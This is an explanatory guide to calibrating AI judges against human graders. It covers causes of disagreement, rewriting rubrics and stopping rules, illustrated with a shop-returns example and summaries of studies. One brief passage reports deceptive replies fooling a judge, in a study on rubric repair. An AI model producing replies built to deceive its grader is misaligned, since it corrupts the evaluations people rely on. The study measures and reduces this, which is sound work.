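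A team that gives the judge a missing fact to see whether the verdict changes also needs to try an irrelevant fact as a control. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models read nautical charts. In one task, the models had to decide whether a change to a chart mattered for safety, and they were right 57.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when they received the relevant facts about the features and their positions, but fell to 49.7% when they received a true but irrelevant fact. A team can use the same design with a judge, although *ENC-QA* did not test judges. If an irrelevant fact changes the judge's verdict as readily as the missing fact does, the missing fact probably did not cause the disagreement.

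### Being unsure and being opposed

Missing information tends to leave people unsure of their verdicts, while a vague criterion can leave them sure and opposed. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured the two separately. Crowd workers rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity, and marked the whole range of ratings they would accept for each item. For a range from *l* to *u* on a scale from 0 to 1:

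ambiguity = average of (*u* − *l*) over all raters

agreement with another rater = (overlap / width of own range) − width of the other range

The subtraction corrects for the overlap that a randomly placed range would produce. If one rater accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.3 to 0.7, the overlap covers 0.5 of the first rater's range. A range as wide as the second rater's would cover 0.4 of it by chance, so the first rater's agreement is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. An item's disagreement score is the negative of the average of these agreement scores.

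New workers then rated the same items with one of two kinds of help. Some saw added context, such as the comment that a toxic-looking comment was replying to. Others saw guidelines that a separate group had written after discussing items they disagreed on. On the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

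Part of these reductions would have happened anyway, because items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. But the other kind of help produced no significant reduction on either set of items, so matching the help to the problem probably matters. The evidence is thin, since each tenth contained only five items. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each high-scoring item only the help indicated by its scores, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither drop was statistically significant.

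The wrong guidelines can also backfire. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines brought raters closer together but made individual raters less sure. Raters were told that antonyms are similar and that words in a "natural progression" are more similar. Those who had never thought of *light* and *dark* as similar now had more to consider, and "natural progression" was never defined.

When verdicts are pass-or-fail, a team can ask both graders whether they would also accept the other verdict. If both would, the team should first look for a missing fact. If each rejects the other's verdict, the team should check the criterion's wording and then what the graders want from a reply. Chen and Zhang's disagreement score can't separate these last two causes, because it covers both unclear instructions and differing perspectives.

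### Trying a ruling, and letting people talk

To test whether a criterion is underspecified, the team can ask the criterion's owner for a one-sentence ruling and add it to the judge's prompt. For the return fee, the ruling might be "If a return fee applies, the reply must mention it." A correct verdict on the original reply is weak evidence, because the ruling nearly states the answer. The team should therefore write several variants, including one reply that mentions the fee and one about an item with no fee. A judge that applies the ruling correctly will pass both and fail a reply that omits an applicable fee.

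Success doesn't prove that the criterion was unclear, because a judge that had overlooked a rule would also do better after a reminder. The outsider's blind label helps to show whether a careful person could have reached the right verdict from the original text.

Discussion among the human raters takes more time but can uncover reasons that nobody wrote down. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied 308 group discussions among crowd workers in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). The workers judged either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Groups of two or three who disagreed about a case exchanged written arguments in two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the labels or "irresolvable", and a case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

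After the discussion, members also said what had caused the disagreement. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a quarter as high when everyone in the group blamed a fuzzy definition as when nobody did, and about a ninth as high when everyone called the case subjective. An unresolved discussion is therefore weak evidence of a persistent difference, because the cause may be a fuzzy definition, which an owner can often fix. The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest, since people who had just failed to agree may have blamed the definition because it was convenient.

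On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed their disagreements became more accurate, while those who only learned that others disagreed showed no detectable improvement. But groups could agree on a wrong answer, and were more likely to do so when members thought the case needed expertise they lacked.

Whoever runs the discussion should record what changed people's minds, because the final labels would look the same whether the disagreement came from a label error or an underspecified criterion. Some of the workers said that other people had pointed out something they had overlooked, which suggests a label error. Others said the group had become clearer about what the task meant, which suggests an underspecified criterion.

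Deferring to the more senior expert resolves a disagreement but doesn't identify its cause. For their chart-safety labels, Pyo and colleagues had an initial expert and a senior expert judge 8,646 cases independently, and used the senior expert's verdict on the 528 where the two differed. This is quick and may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the initial experts made mistakes or the safety rules were unclear.

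### When the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

If people disagree with each other about a criterion as often as the judge disagrees with them, the criterion itself may be the cause. Alnasser and colleagues applied this reasoning to one of the distinctions in their study. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classified whether a model that had been challenged maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of those.

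| Comparison | Four categories | After merging into two |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first expert | kappa 0.52 (70.9% agreement) | kappa 0.67 |
| First and second expert | kappa 0.54 (69.0% agreement) | kappa 0.67 |
| Judge and the experts' shared verdict | 44.9% agreement | 85.2% agreement |

The merged version groups "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", which leaves only the distinction between keeping a claim and dropping it. Merging categories can never reduce the percentage of matching labels, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, so its rise is more informative. Much of the disagreement seems to come from deciding how much change counts as a modification. In one example, a model's first answer is that the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989. After the user objects, its second answer is that the Wall was opened on that date and mostly dismantled in the following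 weeks and months. Alnasser and colleagues class this as a modified claim, but a careful reader could call it a maintained claim with added detail.

The judge may still be at fault even though the kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 are similar. In a simpler case, two people grade 100 replies pass or fail and agree on 80. On each of the other 20, the judge has to match one person or the other, so it matches each of them on 10 on average. If it also matched all 80 shared verdicts, it would agree with each person on an average of 90 replies. A judge that averages only 80, the same as the agreement between the two people, has therefore contradicted *both* of them on 10 replies, and those are the ones to read first.

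The direct check is to compare the judge with the verdicts that both people share. In the study, the judge matched only 44.9% of these with four categories, or 31 of 69 responses. This is hard to reconcile with its 70.9% agreement with the first expert. Even if the judge had sided with the first expert on all 31 responses where the two experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100 responses both labeled. It would then have needed to match 75% of the other 220 responses to reach 70.9% overall. Judges usually do better where people agree, and the paper doesn't explain why this one did so much worse. The subset may have been unusual, or the calculation may contain a mistake.

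The rise to 85.2% after merging suggests that the judge mostly gets the basic question right, though the merged figure probably covers more responses, since experts agree more often on two categories than on four. The choice of judge also matters. GPT-5.4-mini matched Llama's average kappa of 0.67 across the study's four questions but reached only 0.40 on this one. The categories alone can't explain that gap, because both judges applied the same ones to the same responses.

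### Three disputed answers about nautical charts

The nautical-chart benchmark provides harder cases and includes enough of the grading instructions to debate how they should be graded. When an AI model's answer didn't exactly match the reference answer, Pyo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol decide whether the two meant the same thing. Two people independently graded 99 of these answers under the same criteria and agreed on 93. The judge agreed with them on 87 of those 93.

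The instructions allow different wording, including synonyms and additions, if both answers mean the same thing. They don't allow misspelled names, names with words added or removed "so that it refers to a different place or feature", or answers less specific than the reference.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Island | Big Island Passage | Both rejected it | Accepted it |
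| Buckeye Reef | Buckeye Reef 2 | Both accepted it | Rejected it |
| depth contour | contour line | One accepted it, one rejected it | Accepted it |

"Big Island Passage" looks like a judge error. A passage is a stretch of water and an island is land, so the added word makes the name refer to a different feature, which the instructions explicitly rule out. If the question had asked for the name of a waterway and the reference answer had lost its last word, "Big Island Passage" would be factually right. But the judge is instructed to treat the reference as correct, so the fault would lie in the reference answer, and correcting it would fix the case.

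The disagreement over "Buckeye Reef 2" is harder to explain. Both people accepted the name because it identified the correct general location, but the instructions are stricter and require the same place or feature. Buoys often carry a number and the name of the hazard they mark, so "Buckeye Reef 2" could be a buoy near the reef. If the chart shows such a buoy, the judge was right and both people made a label error.

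If no feature has that name, the model may have picked up a stray number from nearby. In that case, the instructions support both verdicts. Names must be spelled as in the reference, which favours rejection, but added words are grounds for rejection only if they make the name refer to a different place, which favours acceptance. Based on the published information, an underspecified criterion seems the most likely cause, but anyone with the chart should check it before asking for a ruling. The judge couldn't check because its prompt contained the question and the two answers but no chart.

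An unclear criterion also best explains the split over "contour line". One person treated it as equivalent to "depth contour", and the other objected that it doesn't specify depth. Contours in the water on a nautical chart normally show depth, so the terms mean the same thing in that context. Without the chart, "contour line" is less specific because contours can also show the height of land. The instructions don't specify whether graders may use context to fill in the missing word. A ruling by the benchmark's makers would settle that question, and they might well choose rejection, because they score recognition of broad categories separately. If two charting experts still disagreed about whether the terms were synonyms after such a ruling, the case would start to look like a persistent difference.

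The first two cases also show why a team should separate false passes from false fails. The judge was too lenient about one added word and arguably too strict about another. Telling it to be more flexible about names might fix "Buckeye Reef 2", but it would make errors like "Big Island Passage" more likely.

### Sorting the 32 disagreements about returns

In the constructed example, the team reads all 32 disagreements, applies the tests where it needs them and asks the owner about the doubtful readings. The results are below.

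| Cause | False passes | False fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Label error | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Criterion | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Persistent difference | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 32 |

Most of the nine replies that the judge wrongly failed concern gifts bought in December. The shop gives customers longer to return these, but the judge's prompt doesn't include the extension, so the judge failed replies that stated the correct, later deadline. Adding the extension to the prompt reverses those verdicts, while adding an unrelated paragraph of policy does not. A grader using last year's policy made three of the five label errors, and the other two were misclicks.

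The three persistent disagreements are about replies that state the whole policy correctly in one dense paragraph. The owner rules that a customer must be able to follow the policy after reading it once. The graders accept the ruling but still disagree about whether an ordinary customer could follow these replies.

Eight of the 13 disagreements caused by the criterion are false passes. The shop deducts a fee from some refunds, and these replies leave it out. The judge passed them because the deadline and the instructions were right. The human grader failed them because a customer who followed the reply would get back less money than expected. The criterion's phrase "the correct return policy" can support either verdict, but the owner said the fee should be included.

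The other five are false fails. The shop's terms vary by country, and in these replies the assistant asks where the customer lives before giving any terms. The judge failed them because they contain no policy, while the grader passed them because the assistant couldn't yet know which policy applied. Arguably, the criterion's wording clearly supports the judge, since a reply that only asks a question doesn't give the customer anything. In that case the criterion would be wrong rather than underspecified. Either way, it has to change, because the owner wants these replies to pass.

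Sorting the disagreements by cause showed that the judge is too strict about December gifts and questions about the customer's country, and too lenient about fees. It had looked slightly too strict overall, with 18 false fails and 14 false passes. A general instruction to be more lenient or more strict would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

The counts are rough, because another 200 replies with the same underlying rates could easily produce 8 cases due to the criterion, or 18. The counts also leave out replies on which the judge and the grader agreed. A different grader may have passed some replies that omitted the fee, as the judge did, and those shared verdicts are wrong under the owner's ruling. Once the team knows that the fee matters, it should therefore search all 200 replies for cases where a fee applied.

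## Rewriting, splitting and adding exceptions

The owner of the returns criterion has ruled that a reply must mention any return fee, and that a reply may ask for the customer's country before giving any terms. These rulings settle the 13 disagreements the criterion caused. The team still has to word them so that the judge and the graders can apply them to new replies.

### Six kinds of edit

The table shows the common edits on constructed examples.

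| Edit | Before | After | Cause it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a term or threshold | The reply states any return fee. | The reply states any return fee, meaning any amount the shop deducts from the refund. | An undefined term |
| Split the criterion | The reply gives the customer the correct return policy. | (a) Every statement about the policy is true for the customer's country. (b) The reply states any return fee. | A phrase that covers several demands |
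| Add an exception | The reply states any return fee. | The reply states any return fee, unless it only asks which country the customer lives in. | A kind of case the text did not provide for |
| Add contrasting examples | The reply explains how to send the item back. | The same text, with "Open your order and choose Print Label" as a pass and "Use the returns page" as a fail. | A threshold that is hard to define, or a judge that misreads the text |
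| Move a part to code | The reply is accurate and has at most 120 words. | The judge checks accuracy, and a program counts the words. | Judge error on something a program can measure |
| Drop the criterion | Customers would find the reply considerate. | (nothing) | A persistent difference on a point the team doesn't need to decide |

Adding a definition is usually the easiest edit. "Return fee" needs one because customers also pay for postage, and a grader could reasonably count that as a fee. But a definition adds new words to interpret, and it can cover the wrong cases. If the shop started charging the fee to the customer's card instead of deducting it from the refund, the definition in the table would no longer cover it. Before approving the wording, the owner should look at a few cases the definition covers and a few it excludes.

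### The edited returns criterion

The team combines a definition, a split and an exception:

> (a) Every statement the reply makes about the return policy is true for the customer's country.
>
> (b) The reply states any return fee, meaning any amount the shop deducts from the refund.
>
> A reply passes if it meets both (a) and (b). As an exception, a reply that only asks which country the customer lives in also passes.

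The eight replies that left out the fee now fail under (b), and the five that asked for the country pass under the exception. The reply that gave the right deadline but left out who pays the postage passes too, because the shop doesn't deduct postage from the refund.

The judge can't apply either part without the shop's terms for each country, so the team adds them to the judge's prompt. The longer deadline for December gifts belongs with those terms rather than in an exception.

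The new text also wrongly passes some replies that the old one would have failed for not giving the policy. A reply that says only "Thank you for your message" meets (a) because it makes no false statement about the policy, and it meets (b) whenever no fee applies. The shop can fix this by adding a separate criterion, "The reply answers the customer's question", but that criterion will need the same exception for replies that ask for the country.

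### Combining the verdicts after a split

A split criterion produces several verdicts, and the team needs a rule for turning them into one. The obvious rule is that every part must pass. Suppose a criterion has five parts and the judge is right about each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five verdicts are right is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The errors fall mostly on good replies. The judge wrongly fails 23% of replies that meet all five parts (1 − 0.95⁵). A reply that breaks exactly one part passes only if the judge misses that fault and is right about the other four, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴). Splitting under this rule therefore makes a judge stricter, even if nobody intended that.

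Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that has the wrong country's terms may get several parts wrong on one reply and none on the next. If the errors always fell on the same replies, all five verdicts would be right 95% of the time. The true figure probably lies between that and the figure for independent errors, and the team can measure it by checking the combined verdict as well as each part.

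Another option is to give each part a weight and add up the points. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI research tools with 2,593 human-written criteria, uses weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, meaning that they set the minimum for an adequate answer. Without such a minimum, a reply can score well despite a serious fault. If true statements are worth 5 points, the fee 4, and tone and layout 2 each, a reply with the wrong deadline can still earn 8 points out of 13. A shop that uses weights should also fail any reply that breaks a mandatory part, whatever its total.

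The team must also decide whether the judge assesses the parts together. The Autorubric toolkit calls the model separately for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this to reduce halo effects, in which a good or bad impression on one point influences the verdict on another. Five calls cost more than one because each repeats the reply and the policy.

### Exceptions that multiply

An exception is easy to write because the team has the troublesome case in front of it, but many exceptions are hard to keep consistent. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs, and the two exceptions in any pair may apply to the same reply and require different verdicts.

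Suppose the shop later adds a rule that a reply about a damaged battery must tell the customer not to post the item. A customer asks how to return a phone with a swollen battery and doesn't name a country. The assistant only asks where the customer lives. This reply passes under the first exception but fails under the new rule. The owner presumably wants it to fail, but the text has to give the safety rule priority.

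Exceptions also accumulate around a single demand. After a few months, the shop might not require the fee in any of these situations:

- The reply only asks for the customer's country.
- The customer has already mentioned the fee.
- The shop has already received the parcel and paid the refund.

All three exist for the same reason. The fee matters because a customer might return something without knowing the cost, and in these cases that can't happen. The team could replace the list with a principle: "The reply states the return fee if the customer could otherwise decide to return the item without knowing about it." This also covers a case nobody had listed, in which a customer has decided to keep the shoes and asks only out of curiosity whether the deadline has passed.

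A principle is worth trying when the owner can state the reason behind the exceptions and new exceptions keep turning up. The judge then has to work out for itself what a customer could decide, so the team should check that the principle leads to the same verdicts as the list on the old cases. The former exceptions can stay in the prompt as examples. A list is better when its items have no common reason. For example, a judge couldn't work out from a principle that the shop accepts returned scarves but not returned hats.

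### Examples, code and deletion

Contrasting examples work best when the two replies differ only in the fact that decides the verdict. One might be "You have 30 days, and we will deduct £4 from your refund", and the other "You have 30 days". If the passing example were also longer and friendlier, the judge might start passing replies for being long or friendly. Examples make the prompt longer, and each pair shows only one boundary between passing and failing. If the team labels an example wrongly, the judge may repeat the mistake on every similar reply.

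Code suits checks that need exact measurement, such as a word count or whether a date falls 30 days after the purchase. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it checks form more easily than meaning. A program that searches for "£4" would miss "four pounds" and accept "free delivery on orders over £4". A program could look up whether a return fee applies to the order, and the judge could decide whether the reply states the fee.

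Little evidence shows how much moving checks to code helps. Han and Kim planned to test this with four automatic checks, for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlap with the source text. But their editor model found no suitable check for any of their 75 sub-criteria, so this stage never ran.

Dropping a criterion makes sense if nobody would act on its verdicts or another criterion already covers the same fault. It also ends a persistent disagreement, but only because the thing people disagree about is no longer measured, so a shop that cares how grieving customers are treated should keep the question about considerate replies.

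### What happened when researchers edited rubrics

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested some of these edits in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. In the first task, the judges scored school essays written for three assignments, on four or five criteria each, such as organisation and word choice. In the second, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether a language model's reply had followed its instructions. For the second task, three experts had graded five replies to each of 50 instructions.

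The judge's task had three versions. In the first, the judge assessed all the criteria in one call. In the second, it assessed each criterion in a separate call. The third also used separate calls but added background on the grading and a good, a middling and a poor example. The human scores always came from the original rubrics.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and the people order each pair of texts. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The essay figures below are simple averages over the 13 criteria.

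| Judge and task | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama, essays | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama, instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Asking each question in a separate call made by far the biggest difference on the instruction task, where judges that answered all the questions at once leaned heavily towards "yes". Context and examples helped GPT-4o on every essay criterion but added little on the instruction task, perhaps because each instruction had its own questions and the examples covered different ones.

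The same additions sometimes hurt Llama. On word choice in the first essay assignment, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Llama also did significantly worse on organisation and sentence fluency. A team that changes its judge model can't assume that its old edits still help. The experiment always added context and examples together, so it can't show which caused either change.

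Huynh and colleagues conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. When GPT-4o gave each essay a single overall score, its agreement with people was 0.437 on the assignment with the most complex rubric, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two. But the three assignments also had different essays and graders, so the rubric may not be the reason for the lower agreement.

Their results show the risk of combining verdicts more clearly. On the first assignment, they also ranked the essays using GPT-4o's separate scores, counting one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Agreement with the human overall scores fell from 0.437 to 0.279, or to 0.401 with context and examples. Part of the drop may come from a difference between the rubrics, since the separate criteria included spelling and grammar, which the people giving overall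 scores had been told to ignore. Splitting a criterion carries the same risk, because the parts together may not measure what the original did.

Both judges date from 2024. Newer models may need fewer examples or be better at handling several questions at once, so these effects could now differ in size, and perhaps in direction.

### One rubric or many parts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that a single rubric usually worked better than a split one. In one comparison, a model scored a text using either the whole rubric in one call or a set of smaller criteria with different weights. The table shows the average gap between the judge's and the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. The first task was grading student essays, and the second was grading how far a model had complied with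 a harmful request.

| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

The single rubric won in all ten comparisons. RAND's significance tests compared each method only with a weaker judge model, but the gaps between methods on harmful requests are much larger than the margins of error.

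The way RAND split the rubrics limits what this shows. A language model, o4-mini, divided each rubric, and software set the weights using 85 invented responses. A person reviewed the result and changed nothing. That process is quite different from a rubric's owner splitting a criterion because graders have confused two demands. The judges are also old by now, and RAND left out models that reason before answering.

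For a biology test, experts had listed the points that a good answer should contain. When the models judging the answers checked those points one at a time, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, the two other small models improved slightly, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance, but Dev and colleagues suggest that small models may have trouble handling many requirements at once.

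Separate calls helped in the essay and instruction experiments. RAND's result seems to conflict with this, possibly because RAND mostly wanted one overall score, while Huynh and colleagues started with several criteria that each needed a score. The returns team wants one verdict too, but it also wants to know whether a reply failed because of a false statement or a missing fee. It could ask about both problems in a single call and check whether separate calls do any better.

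### Having a model write the extra text

The evidence so far on having a language model write the definitions and examples is discouraging. According to Han and Kim's summary of *ResearchRubrics*, concrete examples improved the judges' results, but the results got worse when a language model elaborated the criteria. Sharma and colleagues had people write and review every criterion from the start, partly because reviewers who begin with a model's draft may stay too close to it.

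RAND also had a model expand its rubrics with detailed scoring rules, a role for the judge to play and advice on edge cases. For GPT-4.1, the average error on essays barely changed, from 13.4% to 13.1%, but on harmful requests it rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. RAND suggests that in some cases the extra detail added noise.

A more restrained rewrite seems safer. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 reword whole rubrics and told it not to add new concepts. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each of their three datasets, so the rewording apparently neither hurt nor helped. By contrast, a model asked to elaborate "the correct return policy" might add that the reply should thank the customer and link to the full terms. Nobody at the shop has asked for these additions, though they sound sensible, and every reply that leaves them out would now fail.

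### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether a team can repair a rubric by finding the clauses on which several judges disagree, without human labels. The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The datasets were SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR Topical-Chat (chatbot replies).

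The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided each rubric into sub-criteria, except in HealthBench, which already had 34 separate ones.
2. The judges graded a fifth of the material on every sub-criterion, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges gave different verdicts.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria, up to five per rubric and never more than half. It saw the cases that had split the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, the researchers also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
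4. The judges graded the remaining material with the new text.

Almost any edit might make judges agree more, for instance by adding examples. As a control, the editor also rewrote other sub-criteria in the same way, editing 23 sub-criteria in each version.

Han and Kim measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

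An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They measured agreement with people using a metric suited to each dataset's labels. The table gives the changes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Judges with each other, against the original | Judges with each other, against the control | Judges with people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
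| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control stayed at 0.572, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the experiment found no sign that the judges came closer to the experts. After Han and Kim corrected for making nine comparisons, the other two datasets showed no reliable change on any measure, including the apparent drop on HealthBench.

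For example, suppose three of the five judges pass a reply that leaves out the return fee and two fail it. Only four of the ten pairs of judges agree. If the editor writes that a reply needn't mention the fee, all five judges pass the reply, and if it writes that a reply must mention the fee, all five fail it. All ten pairs agree in both cases, but only one version matches what the shop wants, and the judges' verdicts don't show which.

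Han and Kim also conclude that disagreement between judges can show a team which clause is unclear, but that the team needs human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clause should mean. The control even agreed with people slightly more than the targeted edits did on all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't rule out that clarifying disputed clauses helps. The interval on SummEval runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021. Agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480 when the rubric was broken into a list, then rose to 0.494 after the disputed clauses were rewritten. The rewriting may therefore have helped a little, though neither change is large enough to be sure of.

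The comparison with people also used the five judges' combined score. Combining scores cancels out some of the judges' individual errors, so an edit could help a team that uses only one judge without improving the combined score. An edit could also make a single judge less consistent. After the SummEval edits, Opus and Sonnet contradicted their own earlier scores slightly more often, even though the judges as a group agreed more.

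The edited HealthBench criteria also included no examples and applied to only 15% of the test cases. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor, which may have made it easier for them to agree on the editor's wording. Each clause received only one edit, whereas a team would normally try again.

### Removing disputed criteria, or asking people

A team can use the same signal to decide what to remove. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the judges agree on it:

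score = (1 + replies on which all judges agree) / (2 + replies judged)

The method scores a criterion by taking the number of replies on which all the judges agree, adding 1, and dividing by the total number of replies plus 2. The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion with very few replies from getting an extreme score. If the judges all agree on 18 of 20 replies, the criterion scores 19/22, or 0.86. If they all agree on only 12, it scores 13/22, or 0.59. The method then drops every criterion that scores below a chosen threshold.

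This is less strict than an earlier method that kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every reply. Chen and colleagues show that the earlier rule discards many good criteria. If three judges each make independent errors 5% of the time, a perfectly clear criterion has about a 21% chance of being kept after ten replies.

Filtering raised the kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on JudgmentBench, one of Chen and colleagues' four test sets. Filtering can raise agreement without improving the judges, just as removing the hardest questions from an exam raises the average mark. For the returns team, the filter might well remove the fee requirement, which is the part of the criterion that protects customers from an unexpected charge. Chen and colleagues say that consistent judging is necessary but not enough for experts to endorse a criterion. Their method is most useful when a team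 has far more criteria than it needs.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements to repair rubrics. It selects rubric content by how well that content fits people's preferences between pairs of replies. This raised the judges' accuracy in matching human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over several rubrics and judges. The gain is modest, given that guessing would get 50%.

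Roy and colleagues also found that judges can agree closely on a rubric that is easy to exploit. A second repair to the rubric cut the rate at which deceptive replies fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges (alpha) fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, so a team that looked only at agreement would have rejected the repair.

Preferences are less help with a house rule such as the return fee, which the owner can require even if customers prefer shorter replies.

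### How practitioners revise criteria

In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) watched 15 people at IBM, all experienced in evaluating models, write and revise criteria. The participants judged summaries of an article, emails about an office party, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. They could enter the verdict they expected, run an AI judge and read its explanation.

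Participants made their criteria both more and less detailed. One who wanted an inclusive email added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". Another cut "genders, etc." from a similar criterion. Some added levels to a scale, while others reduced it to yes or no. One added a ban on invented facts to "The summary should be accurate and concise".

The word "inclusive" shows why someone has to be responsible for defining a criterion. Some participants wanted the email to mention many cultures' holidays, and others wanted it to mention none. One took the word to be about money and checked that the gift budget stayed within $40. Each reading could be written as a clear criterion, and a judge might apply each one perfectly but reach opposite verdicts on the same email depending on which it was given.

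Participants most often made their criteria more and more specific to the text at hand. Ashktorab and colleagues found that the resulting criteria worked for summaries of one article but not for summaries of others. For example, a criterion requiring the price and date of a dress sale is no use for an article about an election. The researchers recommend showing people more varied texts while they write criteria. Some participants also wrote long chains of if-then rules, which the researchers thought worked poorly, although they didn't measure the effect on accuracy.

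Some participants changed their expected verdict after reading the judge's explanation, and others switched to a different judge. Either change can raise agreement without improving the criterion. Another participant reported that the explanations exposed the judge's faults, but that rewording the criterion several times did not fix them. In that situation, the judge probably needs to change rather than the criterion.

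The study included only 15 people from one company and used AI judges from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how common these habits are. But any team risks writing over-specific criteria if it revises them while looking at the same few cases. Each new clause fits the replies the team has just read, and the team needs to test it on new replies to learn whether it fits any others.

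## When to stop revising

The returns team has rewritten its criterion and must decide whether to edit it again. The common advice is to keep revising until the judge and the people converge, but teams use "converge" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of convergence

| Meaning | How it can hold while the others fail |
|---|---|
| Agreement reaches a target | The judge and the grader agree on 95% of replies, but the owner keeps reversing earlier rulings and each week brings a new kind of mistake. |
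| No new causes appear | The last 50 disagreements all come from three known causes that nobody has fixed, so agreement is stuck at 80%. |
| Edits stop helping on fresh cases | The judge model can't calculate refund dates, so no wording helps. Agreement is low, and new causes still turn up. |
| The owner's rulings stop changing | The owner has ruled the same way for a month, but the judge still misapplies the rule. |

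Another round of editing is not worth the time once edits no longer improve the judge's verdicts on fresh cases. The judge may still not be good enough to use at that point.

Published procedures often combine several stopping rules. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, refined its judges' instructions until performance stabilised or agreement reached a preset threshold. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model rewrite the prompt of a judge that reviews code changes. Their loop stops when agreement reaches a target, when no disagreements remain, or after five rounds. A limit on rounds controls the cost but doesn't measure the judge's quality. Eliminating every disagreement isn't a safe goal either, because some labels are wrong and competent people disagree about some cases. A prompt that matches every label therefore probably reproduces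 some mistakes.

### Agreement targets

Husain's guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, advises refining the judge's prompt until agreement with the expert is satisfactory, but sets no threshold. Honeycomb passed 90% agreement in three rounds, though Husain warns that results depend on the complexity of the task. Without a fixed threshold, a team can consider how serious mistakes would be, but it may also accept whatever agreement it has reached because it is tired of revising.

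Google's guide for web developers, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, gives a more specific stopping point. In its example, three designers label 30 to 50 outputs of an app that invents slogans and colour palettes. Under the guide, a kappa below 0.61 among the designers means the rubric is too vague. They then group their disagreements, read one another's reasons, update the rubric and repeat the process until they reach 0.61. They turn to the judge, which has separate targets, only after that.

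Starting with the experts makes sense because a judge can't reliably follow a rubric that experts read differently. But 50 outputs are too few for a precise cut-off. If two experts label 50 outputs, half of them good, a measured kappa of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8.

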